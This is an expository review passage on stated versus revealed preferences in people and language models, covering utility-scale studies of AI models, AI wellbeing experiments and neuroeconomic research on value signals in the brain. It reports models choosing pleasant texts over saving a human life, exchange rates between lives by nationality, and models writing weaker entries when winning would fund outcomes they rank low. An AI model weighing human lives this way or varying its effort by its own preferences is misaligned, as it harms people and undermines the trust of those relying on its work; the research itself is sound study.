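In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to refuse it. So the public norm would require a model to treat others fairly and also allow it to demand fair treatment for its user. If human raters apply the same norm in post-training, they will reward equal splits, and a model could learn to make them for its users without caring about either player.

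## Stated and revealed preferences in people and language models

A stated preference is what a person or model claims to prefer when asked in general terms. A revealed preference is what their choices among concrete options imply they prefer. The two often differ in people, and economists have measured the difference for decades, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

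People usually say they would pay more than they actually do, an excess economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had used the same method to ask for hypothetical and real payments. The hypothetical sum was 1.35 times the real one in the median comparison and many times larger in a few. In 2020, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt pooled studies of consumer goods alone and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average.

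Some of the bias comes from the wish to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability. Telling an interviewer that you would give £20 to protect a wetland makes you look generous and costs nothing. The same wish distorts answers unrelated to money, and when researchers check surveys against electoral records, they find that some people who claimed to have voted had not.

### An auction that rewards honesty

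Asking for real money removes the exaggeration, but a buyer hoping for a bargain then has a reason to name less than the item is worth to her. Economists call a method incentive-compatible if the chooser does best by answering truthfully. The usual such method for a single good is an auction that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised in 1964. The bidder names a sum, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She buys the item at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and otherwise buys nothing.

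Suppose a snack is worth £2 to her, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £4. Bidding £3 instead of £2 changes the result only when the price lands between £2 and £3, and then she pays more than the snack is worth. Bidding £1 changes the result only when the price lands between £1 and £2, and then she misses a purchase she would have been glad of. Her average gain in pounds from a bid of $b$ is

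$$\int_0^b \frac{2-p}{4}\,dp = \frac{2b - b^2/2}{4},$$

which comes to 50p if she bids £2 and 37.5p if she bids £1 or £3. Honesty pays because her bid affects whether she buys but never what she pays.

The incentive is weak close to the right answer, though, since a bid of £2.20 costs her half a penny on average. People also misunderstand the rules. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott ran a version of the auction for sellers. They gave people a card worth exactly $2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. Only about one in six came within five cents of $2 on the first attempt. So even with real payment and good rules, the auction measures subjective value imperfectly.

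### Fitting a utility scale to a model's choices

A language model can name a bid, but it has no money to give up, so researchers ask it to choose between outcomes instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach that most later work follows. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and showed them in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always swapped the order of the options as well.

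Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm picked the pairs that seemed closest in value and that it had compared least often so far.

To turn the answers into a scale, the researchers used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s for human judgements. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, the researcher first computes

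$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

The chooser then takes outcome 1 with probability $\Phi(d)$, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$.

Suppose the means are 1.0 for a car, 0.4 for $1,000 and −0.6 for a parrot, and that every variance is 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. The model should choose the car over the money with probability $\Phi(0.6)$, or 73%, and the money over the parrot with probability $\Phi(1.0)$, or 84%. It should then choose the car over the parrot with probability $\Phi(1.6)$, or 95%. In practice the researcher works backwards, adjusting the means and variances until they fit the observed choices, and then checks the predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. If a model made the first two choices at these rates but often chose the parrot over the car, no means and variances would fit its choices well.

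Mazeika and colleagues found that the scale predicted choices better as models grew larger. The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, though this is not evidence that their preferences match people's. The researchers attribute the similarity to overlapping training text.

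The numbers on such a scale have no natural unit, so comparing a person's scale with a model's can't show which of them cares more. The scale also has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every mean doesn't change the probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues call their data stated preferences. Under the definitions used here, they are revealed preferences because the options are concrete, although the choices are hypothetical. The model never receives the car, so it is in the same position as the person who promises £20 for the wetland.

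### Wording and the order of options

The researchers tested whether superficial changes to the questions would change the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the request and inserted long software logs before it. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

A high correlation is compatible with large changes in what the numbers imply, however. The most widely quoted result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers had fitted each country with a curve

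$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. With $a = 0.5$, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 0.35 gives two to one. The researchers' utilities ran from about −3 to 3, so a modest shift on the scale makes the difference between a shocking exchange rate and a mild one.

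The wording of the question can produce such a shift. The original question doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option, so a model could reasonably read it as asking which news it would rather hear. In one rerun with GPT-4o, spelling out who would die under each option reduced the exchange rate from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The order of the countries stayed the same, so the rankings from this method seem safer to trust than the exchange rates.

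The order of the options also matters. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever one was A. In both orders, it chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick an option. When they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, the scale predicted new choices much better. Their inference is convincing for the car, because the model's preference reverses as the sum goes from below $3,000 to above it.

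In weaker models, the order of the options can influence choices more than their content does. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features of a hotel room by fitting a formula to their choices. Order bias persisted in Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in smaller models it was too strong for the formula to be fitted.

### General principles against concrete scenarios

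All these questions are concrete. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked whether the principles a model endorses in general predict what it chooses in particular. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and a set of scenarios for each question. Their simplest measure is

$$D = |P(\text{follows the principle in scenarios}) - P(\text{endorses it in general})|.$$

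A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and followed it in half the scenarios would score 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.36. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity, at 0.62, and least on fairness, at 0.20. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although it took sides in the scenarios.

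Some of the deviations look like real inconsistencies, similar to those people show. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others demanded an equal bonus, it chose the explanation that he wanted more money. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's position, it instead chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

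Others are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but accepting the sacrifice of one person does not commit anyone to accepting the sacrifice of two. In another set, the general question was whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. The model answered yes, then chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter and the richer one when playing Kate. The general question was about what people do and the scenarios were about what two characters would do, so none of these answers states the model's own preference. The averages of 0.37 and 0.36 therefore probably overstate the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

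The researchers also compute a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, and interpret GPT-4.1's higher average (0.70, against 0.42 for Gemini) as a deeper change in its internal reasoning. But both measures use only the models' answers. The divergence is also larger for a shift that starts close to certainty. A fall from 90% to 50% scores 0.51, while an equal fall from 70% to 30% scores 0.34. GPT-4.1's average may therefore be higher simply because it gives more one-sided answers to general questions.

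### When models may decline to choose

Claude's neutral answers raise a difficulty for all this work, since forcing a choice creates the appearance of a preference where there may be none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get stated preferences, they asked the models to compare pairs of values in the abstract. To get revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas and counted each choice of action as a win for some values over others. They calculated the rank correlation between the two resulting rankings of the values, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

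In some conditions the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended. The result changed with where the researchers allowed this:

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract comparisons only | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
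| Abstract comparisons and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The explanation is that the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The comparisons in which a model did take a side predicted its forced choices in the dilemmas fairly well. Leaving out neutral answers to the dilemmas as well removed too much data. Some Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, and a ranking built from the few remaining choices is mostly noise.

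The higher correlations may also be based on too few comparisons. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model judges each pair once and gives a neutral answer on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, but placing all 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. So there is no reason to treat 0.7 as the true correlation and 0.2 as the distorted one.

A model may give a neutral answer because it is indifferent, because it needs more detail, or because it was trained to avoid taking sides, as Gu and colleagues suspect of Claude. A neutral answer is evidence about the model's preferences only if it comes from indifference.

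Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into the prompt before the dilemmas. The correlation rose modestly in a few models and fell in many others, including all the Claude models they tested.

### Asking models which conversation made them happier

In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety applied Thurstone's method to conversations instead of hypothetical outcomes. They generated transcripts ranging from clerical chores and creative work to insults and attempts to make a model break its rules. According to Williams, they placed two transcripts in a model's context, labelled as though the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this with 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as text. Separately, they asked models to rate single conversations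 from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy).

The choices were coherent enough to fit a scale, especially in larger models. Across 42 of the models, the average correlation between the choices and the self-ratings was 0.47, and the two agreed more closely in more capable models. A correlation of that size means that either measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Because both measures come from questions about happiness, their agreement shows that a model's answers on the subject are roughly consistent. The same pattern would appear if the answers were merely polite, with warmer answers for better experiences.

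The researchers used another technique to find a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. On the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, a user in crisis −1.34 and an attempted jailbreak −1.63. A novelist inventing a kind and conscientious assistant would probably write a similar list.

The team also searched for the inputs that models prefer most strongly, which it calls euphorics. One text, for Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and soft grass under bare feet. In contrived settings, models chose such texts over saving a human life. The euphorics also raised self-ratings and made responses more cheerful, although the researchers had optimised them only for the forced choices. They take this as evidence that all the measures reflect one underlying state. But pleasant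 text might make whatever a model writes next more pleasant, including its choice between A and B. A language model has no body with which to feel soft grass, so its choice of such a description over a human life suggests that the choices partly follow the tone of the text.

One measure did use the models' internal activations. In 12 open-weight models, the researchers trained linear probes to predict each conversation's position on the scale from the activations at its end. The probes predicted 82.9% of choices correctly, compared with 84.6% for the scale fitted to the choices. The information was therefore present before anyone asked the model how it felt. However, a probe that had only learned to tell jailbreaks from thank-you notes might do nearly as well, and the researchers did not test whether steering along the probe's direction had any effect.

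### The stop button

Ren and colleagues also told models in the prompt that they could call a function, `end_conversation()`, at any point, and that the conversation would otherwise continue. Models were more likely to call it in conversations that scored low on the scale, which the researchers compare to an animal's escape behaviour. This is the study's best evidence that the scale is related to motivation, because it links models' reports about conversations to an action that ends them.

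Williams gives several reasons for caution. The relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, though he doesn't think this decisive, since a model could dislike a conversation and still have good reason to continue. A more serious problem is that models learn during training which topics are inappropriate. Judging a request inappropriate could lead a model both to end the conversation and to report sadness afterwards, without any state like displeasure connecting the two. The researchers did not intervene on the models' internal states, so different features of different conversations could have led models to press the button through separate mechanisms. They also gave models no way to prolong a conversation, so it is unknown whether models would seek more of the ones that score well.

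Testing models on conversations where the two explanations predict different behavior would help. One example is a request to reformat a spreadsheet for the fortieth time, which is tedious but appropriate. Another is a friendly, witty chat about how to deceive an insurer, which is agreeable but inappropriate. A model that ended the second conversation but never the first would be following a rule about content.

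### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a preference is a motive, offering the preferred outcome should affect how hard the chooser works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests for this effect in seven language models.

They first fitted Thurstone scales to the models' choices among policies and among lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The scales predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's scale. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had offered to fund.

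The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries improved when the prompt urged the models to try hard, winning 77% of comparisons, so the models had room to do better. The prize did have some effect, because when winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no prize.

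An exhortation is an instruction, so a model's response to it is not evidence that the model wants anything either. The study also had no human participants, so it is unclear how much better a person would write if doing so led a sponsor to save lives in one country rather than another. Still, the result is a serious problem for the view that a coherent utility scale reveals a model's goals. Zhou and Ackerman cite related work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

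Preferences may influence where a model goes more than how hard it tries. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated topic preferences correlated with their movements in a virtual environment, more clearly in some models than in others.

### Why the gap may differ between people and models

When people's stated and revealed preferences differ, researchers can often find the cause by removing it and seeing the gap shrink. Hypothetical bias shrinks when the money is real, and flattering answers become less common when respondents are anonymous. Lapses in self-control explain other cases. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack a week in advance, then let them change their minds when it arrived. Many who had chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one. These explanations assume that a person's wants last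 from one question to the next, and that something distorts either her answer or her action.

A model may have no lasting preference for its answers to distort. A question about principles resembles an ethics essay or a company policy, a dilemma resembles a story, and a model trained on both kinds of text can continue each in the usual way. The gap between its stated and revealed preferences would then be only a difference between two prompts. The failure of Mahajan and colleagues' reminders fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the correlation of 0.7 between abstract values and choices in dilemmas. Post-training on the same principles could have caused that correlation.

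The contrast between people and models is less sharp than it looks. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people who choose a safe bet over a risky one will often put a higher price on the risky one. Some of these experiments used real money, and nobody was protecting a self-image. Many psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences in response to the question. Models sometimes respond as if they cared about appearances. In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found that models describe their personalities more favourably when given enough questions to recognise a personality test. People do this too, and the models may have learned it from them.

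### Eliciting preferences under shared conditions

Gu and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues tested only models, and the studies of hypothetical bias tested only people. A proper comparison would give people and models the same general questions and concrete choices. The wording would have to state what happens under each option, and each pair of options would have to appear in both orders. Respondents should have separate answers for being indifferent, needing more detail and refusing to take sides. The experimenter could then also ask for a forced choice, so that there would still be enough choices to compare if many answers were neutral.

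Each person would need to make enough choices to estimate a separate preference scale for them, because the averaged choices of people with firm but opposite preferences can look the same as those of a single model with no firm preference. The model would have to keep one persona throughout, for the same reasons that role-play is hard to exclude.

Most importantly, the choices would need consequences that people and models can both undergo, which rules out money but not tasks. A person and a model can each choose between proofreading a contract and writing a story, and then have to do the task they chose. Both can stop early if the experimenter gives them a button to end the task.

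Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so both need to be measured. Two doctors who both want a patient to recover may prescribe different drugs because they disagree about the odds. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be for that decision to be the best one. Doing the same with people would help experimenters avoid mistaking a difference in what people expect for a difference in what they want.

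## Evidence for a common value signal in the brain

People often choose between things that have almost nothing in common, such as an hour's sleep and a film. Someone who valued every good on a single scale would need only 100 values for 100 goods, and could compare two goods she had never seen together. If she instead learned an exchange rate for every pair, she would need 4,950 rates.

A single scale also rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring lobster to steak, steak to salmon and salmon to lobster, because lobster would then have to be worth more than itself.

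For these reasons, many neuroeconomists expected brains to have a common currency, and many now think they have found one. Whether they are right matters for comparisons with networks, because if brains have no such scale, computing one would make a network less like a person.

### Money now or later

In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned people who chose between $20 at once and a larger sum later. They fitted the hyperbolic formula to each person's choices to estimate that person's impatience, $k$. For example, $40 in 30 days is worth about $31 to someone with a $k$ of 0.01 per day and $10 to someone with a $k$ of 0.1. Because subjective value falls much faster with delay for the impatient person, a brain region that tracked it would respond to delay differently in the two people, while a region that tracked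 only amount and delay would respond the same way in both.

Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and a region further back in the brain varied with each person's subjective value. This was an advance on earlier scanning studies, most of which had related brain activity to objective quantities such as reward size.

But the alternative was always $20, so the experiment can't show whether activity in a region tracks the offer's value or the offer's advantage over the alternative. The experiment also involved only one kind of good.

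### Neurons that follow the value of juice

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from single OFC neurons in monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey treats 3 units of apple juice as equal to 1 of grape, as in an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007). Its choices will vary a little from trial to trial, so researchers estimate the exchange rate by fitting a curve:

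$$P(\text{apple}) = \Phi\left(a_0 + a_1 \ln \frac{q_{\text{apple}}}{q_{\text{grape}}}\right)$$

Here each $q$ is an amount of juice, $\Phi$ is the same function as in Thurstone's method, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are numbers the researcher adjusts to fit the choices. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when the ratio of apple to grape is $e^{-a_0/a_1}$. With $a_0 = -3.3$ and $a_1 = 3$, that ratio is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. This monkey would take 2 units of apple juice over 1 of grape 11% of the time, 3 units 50% and 4 units 80%.

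Once the exchange rate is known, the experimenter can express every offer in units of apple juice and check which quantity each neuron's firing tracks. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of cell. The table shows what each type would represent in two choices.

| Type of cell | 2 grape or 4 apple; monkey takes grape | 1 grape or 6 apple; monkey takes apple |
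|---|---|---|
| Offer value (grape) | 6 | 3 |
| Offer value (apple) | 4 | 6 |
| Chosen value | 6 | 6 |
| Chosen juice | Grape | Apple |

These variables explained the neurons' activity better than many others the researchers tried, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so the neurons were encoding the values of the juices rather than of the actions.

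A chosen value cell responds equally to 6 units of apple juice and 2 of grape, as a common currency requires. But its signal depends on which juice the monkey takes, so it is more likely to be a result of the decision than an input to it. Offer value cells are better candidates for the input, but each represents the value of only one juice. To choose, the brain would have to compare the activity of two groups of cells, which works only if both groups represent value on the same scale.

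Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) that track the value of apple juice do so in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Choices based on such values can't form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Consistent with this, a study by Camille and colleagues found that people with OFC damage made cyclic choices between combinations of foods significantly more often than other people did.

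In another respect the two groups use different scales, because each cell adjusts to the range of values on offer. Suppose that in one session the grape offers are worth between 0 and 12 and the apple offers between 0 and 6, and that both groups of cells fire at 0 to 12 spikes per second. Each unit of value then adds 1 spike per second in the grape cells and 2 in the apple cells. If the monkey is offered grape and apple juice that are each worth 6, the grape cells fire at 6 spikes per second and the apple cells at 12. A brain that simply chose the juice with the higher firing rate would always choose apple over grape in this case, even though the two offers are worth the same.

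According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), changing the range of values does not change monkeys' preferences, so the decision circuit must correct somewhere for the way offer value cells adapt their firing rates to that range. These firing rates are therefore not a common currency by themselves, though the circuit as a whole may still compute one.

### Thirst, satiety and damage to the OFC

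A value signal relevant to motivation should also change when a reward is devalued. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys that chose between bundles of blackcurrant and grape juice. As they drank, they gave up less and less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice. Grape juice had therefore lost value relative to blackcurrant, and the responses of OFC neurons changed to match.

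A normal monkey that has eaten its fill of one food switches to another, but monkeys without an OFC do so much less. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central OFC or the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion, impairs this adjustment, while damage to several other frontal regions or to the hippocampus does not. Monkeys with central OFC damage still become sated and still have basic food preferences, but they lose the ability to adjust their choices to their current state.

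### Shifting choices with an electric current

Stimulation provides more direct evidence that these signals cause choices. Ideally, an experimenter would excite only the cells for apple juice and see whether the monkey chose it more often, but cells for different juices are mixed together in the OFC. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in two ways.

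In the first experiment, the monkey saw the offers one after the other, and on about half the trials a strong current of at least 100 microamps disrupted the OFC during one of them. The main effect, which Barack's review mentions, was a bias towards the other offer. Current during the first offer pushed choices towards the second across 29 pooled sessions, and current during the second pushed them towards the first across another 25. Only current during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, also made choices more erratic.

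The other experiment relied on the way the cells adjust to the range of values. Two monkeys saw both offers at once while a weaker current of 50 microamps made nearby cells fire slightly more. In the session described above, an extra 0.6 spikes per second would be like adding 0.6 to the value of the grape juice but only 0.3 to that of the apple juice. The current should therefore favour whichever juice has the wider range of values.

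Over 97 sessions, the current shifted the monkeys' choices in the predicted direction on average. Ballesta and colleagues call the correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in choices strong, but at about 0.34 or slightly more, it would not predict the outcome of a single session very well. In their best control, they ran 33 pairs of sessions with the same two juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually moved as predicted. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when the chosen juice is worth more.

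Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, tried still weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamps. These made choices less consistent when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. Stimulation during the second offer did not shift the exchange rate between the juices. The monkeys made no more errors than usual and did not fall back on habits such as repeating their last choice. The researchers conclude that the OFC helps to compare values as well as to represent them.

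Evidence from rodents is more mixed. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that silencing part of the OFC severely disrupted choices between juices. The mice tended to repeat their last choice or lick on one side. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that in rodents, different groups of cells track the amount of food and the delay before it arrives. If so, the rodent OFC does not combine amount and delay into one value.

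In monkeys, at least, OFC activity responds to satiety and influences choice, so it meets two of the criteria for motivation set out earlier. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies choosing a career or whom to marry, but these experiments can't establish that because they tested only a few monkeys choosing between drinks such as juice.

### Goods that are less alike

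One study of monkeys did use very different goods. Watson and Platt let male macaques choose between juice alone and a different amount of juice with a picture of another monkey. The males gave up some juice to see the hindquarters of females, and the activity of OFC neurons tracked the value implied by this trade.

Human scanning studies cover a wider range of choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list experiments in which people traded money against food, risk or delay, accepted different chances of electric shocks, or weighed the number of lives at stake against the odds of a rescue. In all of them, activity in the medial or central OFC followed subjective value. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 13 scanning studies, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher found that responses to different kinds of reward overlapped in part of the vmPFC and neighbouring OFC.

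An overlap in location does not by itself show a common currency, because separate neurons for food and money could share a voxel and use unrelated scales. To show one, a researcher has to find that a snack and a sum of money produce the same signal when the person values them equally.

The location is also a problem, because human scans tend to show value nearer the midline than the monkey recordings do, in an area with different connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several explanations: the two species' regions may not correspond exactly, the monkeys had long training, and fMRI loses signal in the central OFC. Activity near the midline may also reflect bodily responses to reward, such as a change in heart rate, rather than value.

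Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, looked for both shared and separate value signals in 20 people. The participants chose between two tones, two coloured patterns, or a tone and a pattern, and learned from feedback which option currently gave more reward. Activity in the vmPFC tracked value whether people heard or saw the option. Some parts of the lateral and posterior OFC tracked value only for sounds, and others only for sights. This separation disappeared when people were told which option to pick, so it was not just a response to hearing or seeing.

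An earlier study by Shuster and Levy also found a shared signal in the vmPFC, but it found separate signals only in sensory areas, so the two studies' results differ for the OFC. However, every option in Dang and colleagues' experiment led to the same kind of reward, money. The shared signal therefore shows that the vmPFC can combine different cues to one good, but not that it can compare different goods.

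Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, did compare different goods. They asked 14 people to bid for snacks, household goods and pairs of these items, and then scanned each of them over three days and more than 900 choices. People bid less for a pair than for its parts. The fitted rule, in dollars, was roughly

$$v_{\text{pair}} = 0.83 + 0.73\,(v_1 + v_2),$$

so two items worth $4 each would fetch about $6.70 together and not $8.

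The researchers then trained a regression to predict the value of single items from patterns of brain activity. The same regression could also predict the value of pairs in many parts of the prefrontal cortex, and no region seemed to represent only the value of pairs. This supports a general value signal. But vmPFC activity fitted a person's bids better when the researchers expressed each bid relative to other bids for the same type of option. For example, $4 was above average for a single item but below average for a pair, and vmPFC activity reflected this difference even though single-item and pair trials came in random order.

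The participants always chose between an option and a sum of money near their typical bid for that category, never between a $4 item and a $4 pair. If they had, a signal that was high for one and low for the other would have biased their choice unless something corrected it, as in the monkeys' OFC.

### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but deny that it normally does so to make choices. They define value as a single number that each option has independently of the others, on a scale that covers food, water, free time and everything else. A signal that only ranks the options against each other, or that changes with the alternative, would not count.

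They argue that such numbers are hard to compute and usually unnecessary. A very thirsty person will take an orange over a car, and someone who needs to cross town will take the car, without working out the value of either. If two options meet the same need about equally well, the chooser can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice.

Many choices that seem to require values also fit simple rules. In one puzzle, a gambler wins $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each result adds 50 cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this is because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. According to Hayden and Niv, to explain the refusals, the value of money would have to level off so quickly that the same formula fails elsewhere,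 and simple rules fit people's answers better.

The same worry applies to choices between juices. A monkey that followed the rule "take grape unless there is more than three times as much apple" would appear to have an exchange rate of 3 without calculating any values. Its neurons' activity might still correlate with the fitted values, because the animal attends more to better offers or prepares more vigorously to act on them.

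Attention and vigour are less plausible explanations for the stimulation results, because the same current at the same site favoured one juice or the other depending on the range of amounts on offer, as expected if the current added to the juices' values. Hayden and Niv's argument is stronger against the many human studies that report only a correlation. They add that if an apple's value can change because someone has just looked at an orange, then value is compatible with any choice and has no explanatory power.

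Walasek and Brown make a different objection in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. They think people do compare options on a scale, but one that suits the occasion, which they call a covering value. They imagine two candidates for a university job. One scores 62 on a measure of research impact and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. A committee can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but in their view it can't say whether a 22-point lead in research outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching, because no higher scale covers both.

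People who combine rankings instead of values can end up with inconsistent preferences. Suppose that research ranks three candidates A, B, C, teaching ranks them B, C, A, and administrative skill ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. Scoring the candidates on a single scale would prevent this cycle. Walasek and Brown connect the problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can avoid every such defect.

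They concede that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and they set aside choices between gambles. Their view is compatible with much of the evidence for a common currency. Juices could share the covering value of being good to drink, and a neuron that tracks that value would look the same as one that tracks value in general. It is harder for them to explain why macaques gave up juice for pictures.

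A third challenge comes from choices between options people know from experience and options described to them. Someone picking a film, for example, may have to weigh how much she enjoyed one director's past films against good reviews of a film by a director she doesn't know. In nine experiments summarised in *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, people learned by trial and error how well some options paid, then chose between these and lotteries with stated odds. They gave far too little weight to what they had learned. The researchers ruled out poor learning, forgetting and a lack of incentive as explanations.

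The experiments show that an option's effective value depends on how the chooser learned about it, which many models of the common currency ignore. The researchers argue that a common scale should make it easy to compare options known from experience with options whose odds are stated. This does not seem to follow, because a person could put both options on one scale and still distrust her own experience when official odds are available.

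### A comparison signal that may be an artefact

Many researchers believe that people decide by accumulating evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. In electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, the supposed sign of this process is a signal that rises until the person responds, and more slowly when the choice is hard.

Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, recorded EEG while people chose between consumer goods. One signal appeared after the goods came into view and varied with how much people liked the pair as a whole. Another preceded the response and varied with how difficult the choice was. This second signal did not match what evidence accumulation predicts, because it peaked more than half a second too early and was larger for easy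 choices instead of hard ones.

Their explanation is that a reaction to the options can look like a decision. Suppose the pictures always cause a burst of activity that peaks 700 milliseconds after they appear. The burst then peaks 100 milliseconds before a response made at 800 milliseconds, but 400 milliseconds before one made at 1,100. When a researcher aligns the trials to the moment of response and averages them, the fast trials show a steep late rise and the slow ones an earlier, flatter rise, as though evidence had accumulated more slowly.

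Frömer and colleagues reanalysed four earlier studies, three of them about perception rather than value, with a method that separates reactions to the options from activity tied to the response. This removed the apparent accumulation before the response. A signal can therefore follow value during a choice without helping to make the choice. The result doesn't count directly against a common currency, since a reaction to how much one likes a pair of goods could itself use a single scale.

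### Value in decisions and value in learning

Sripada replies to the critics by splitting the common currency hypothesis into several claims. In the decision phase, a common currency would be a scale for comparing options at the time of choice. In the learning phase, it would be a scale on which the brain registers how well things turned out, to adjust its later tendencies. A habit may bypass value when it produces an action, but past rewards may still have built the habit. Actions that bypass value are therefore evidence only against a common currency in the decision phase.

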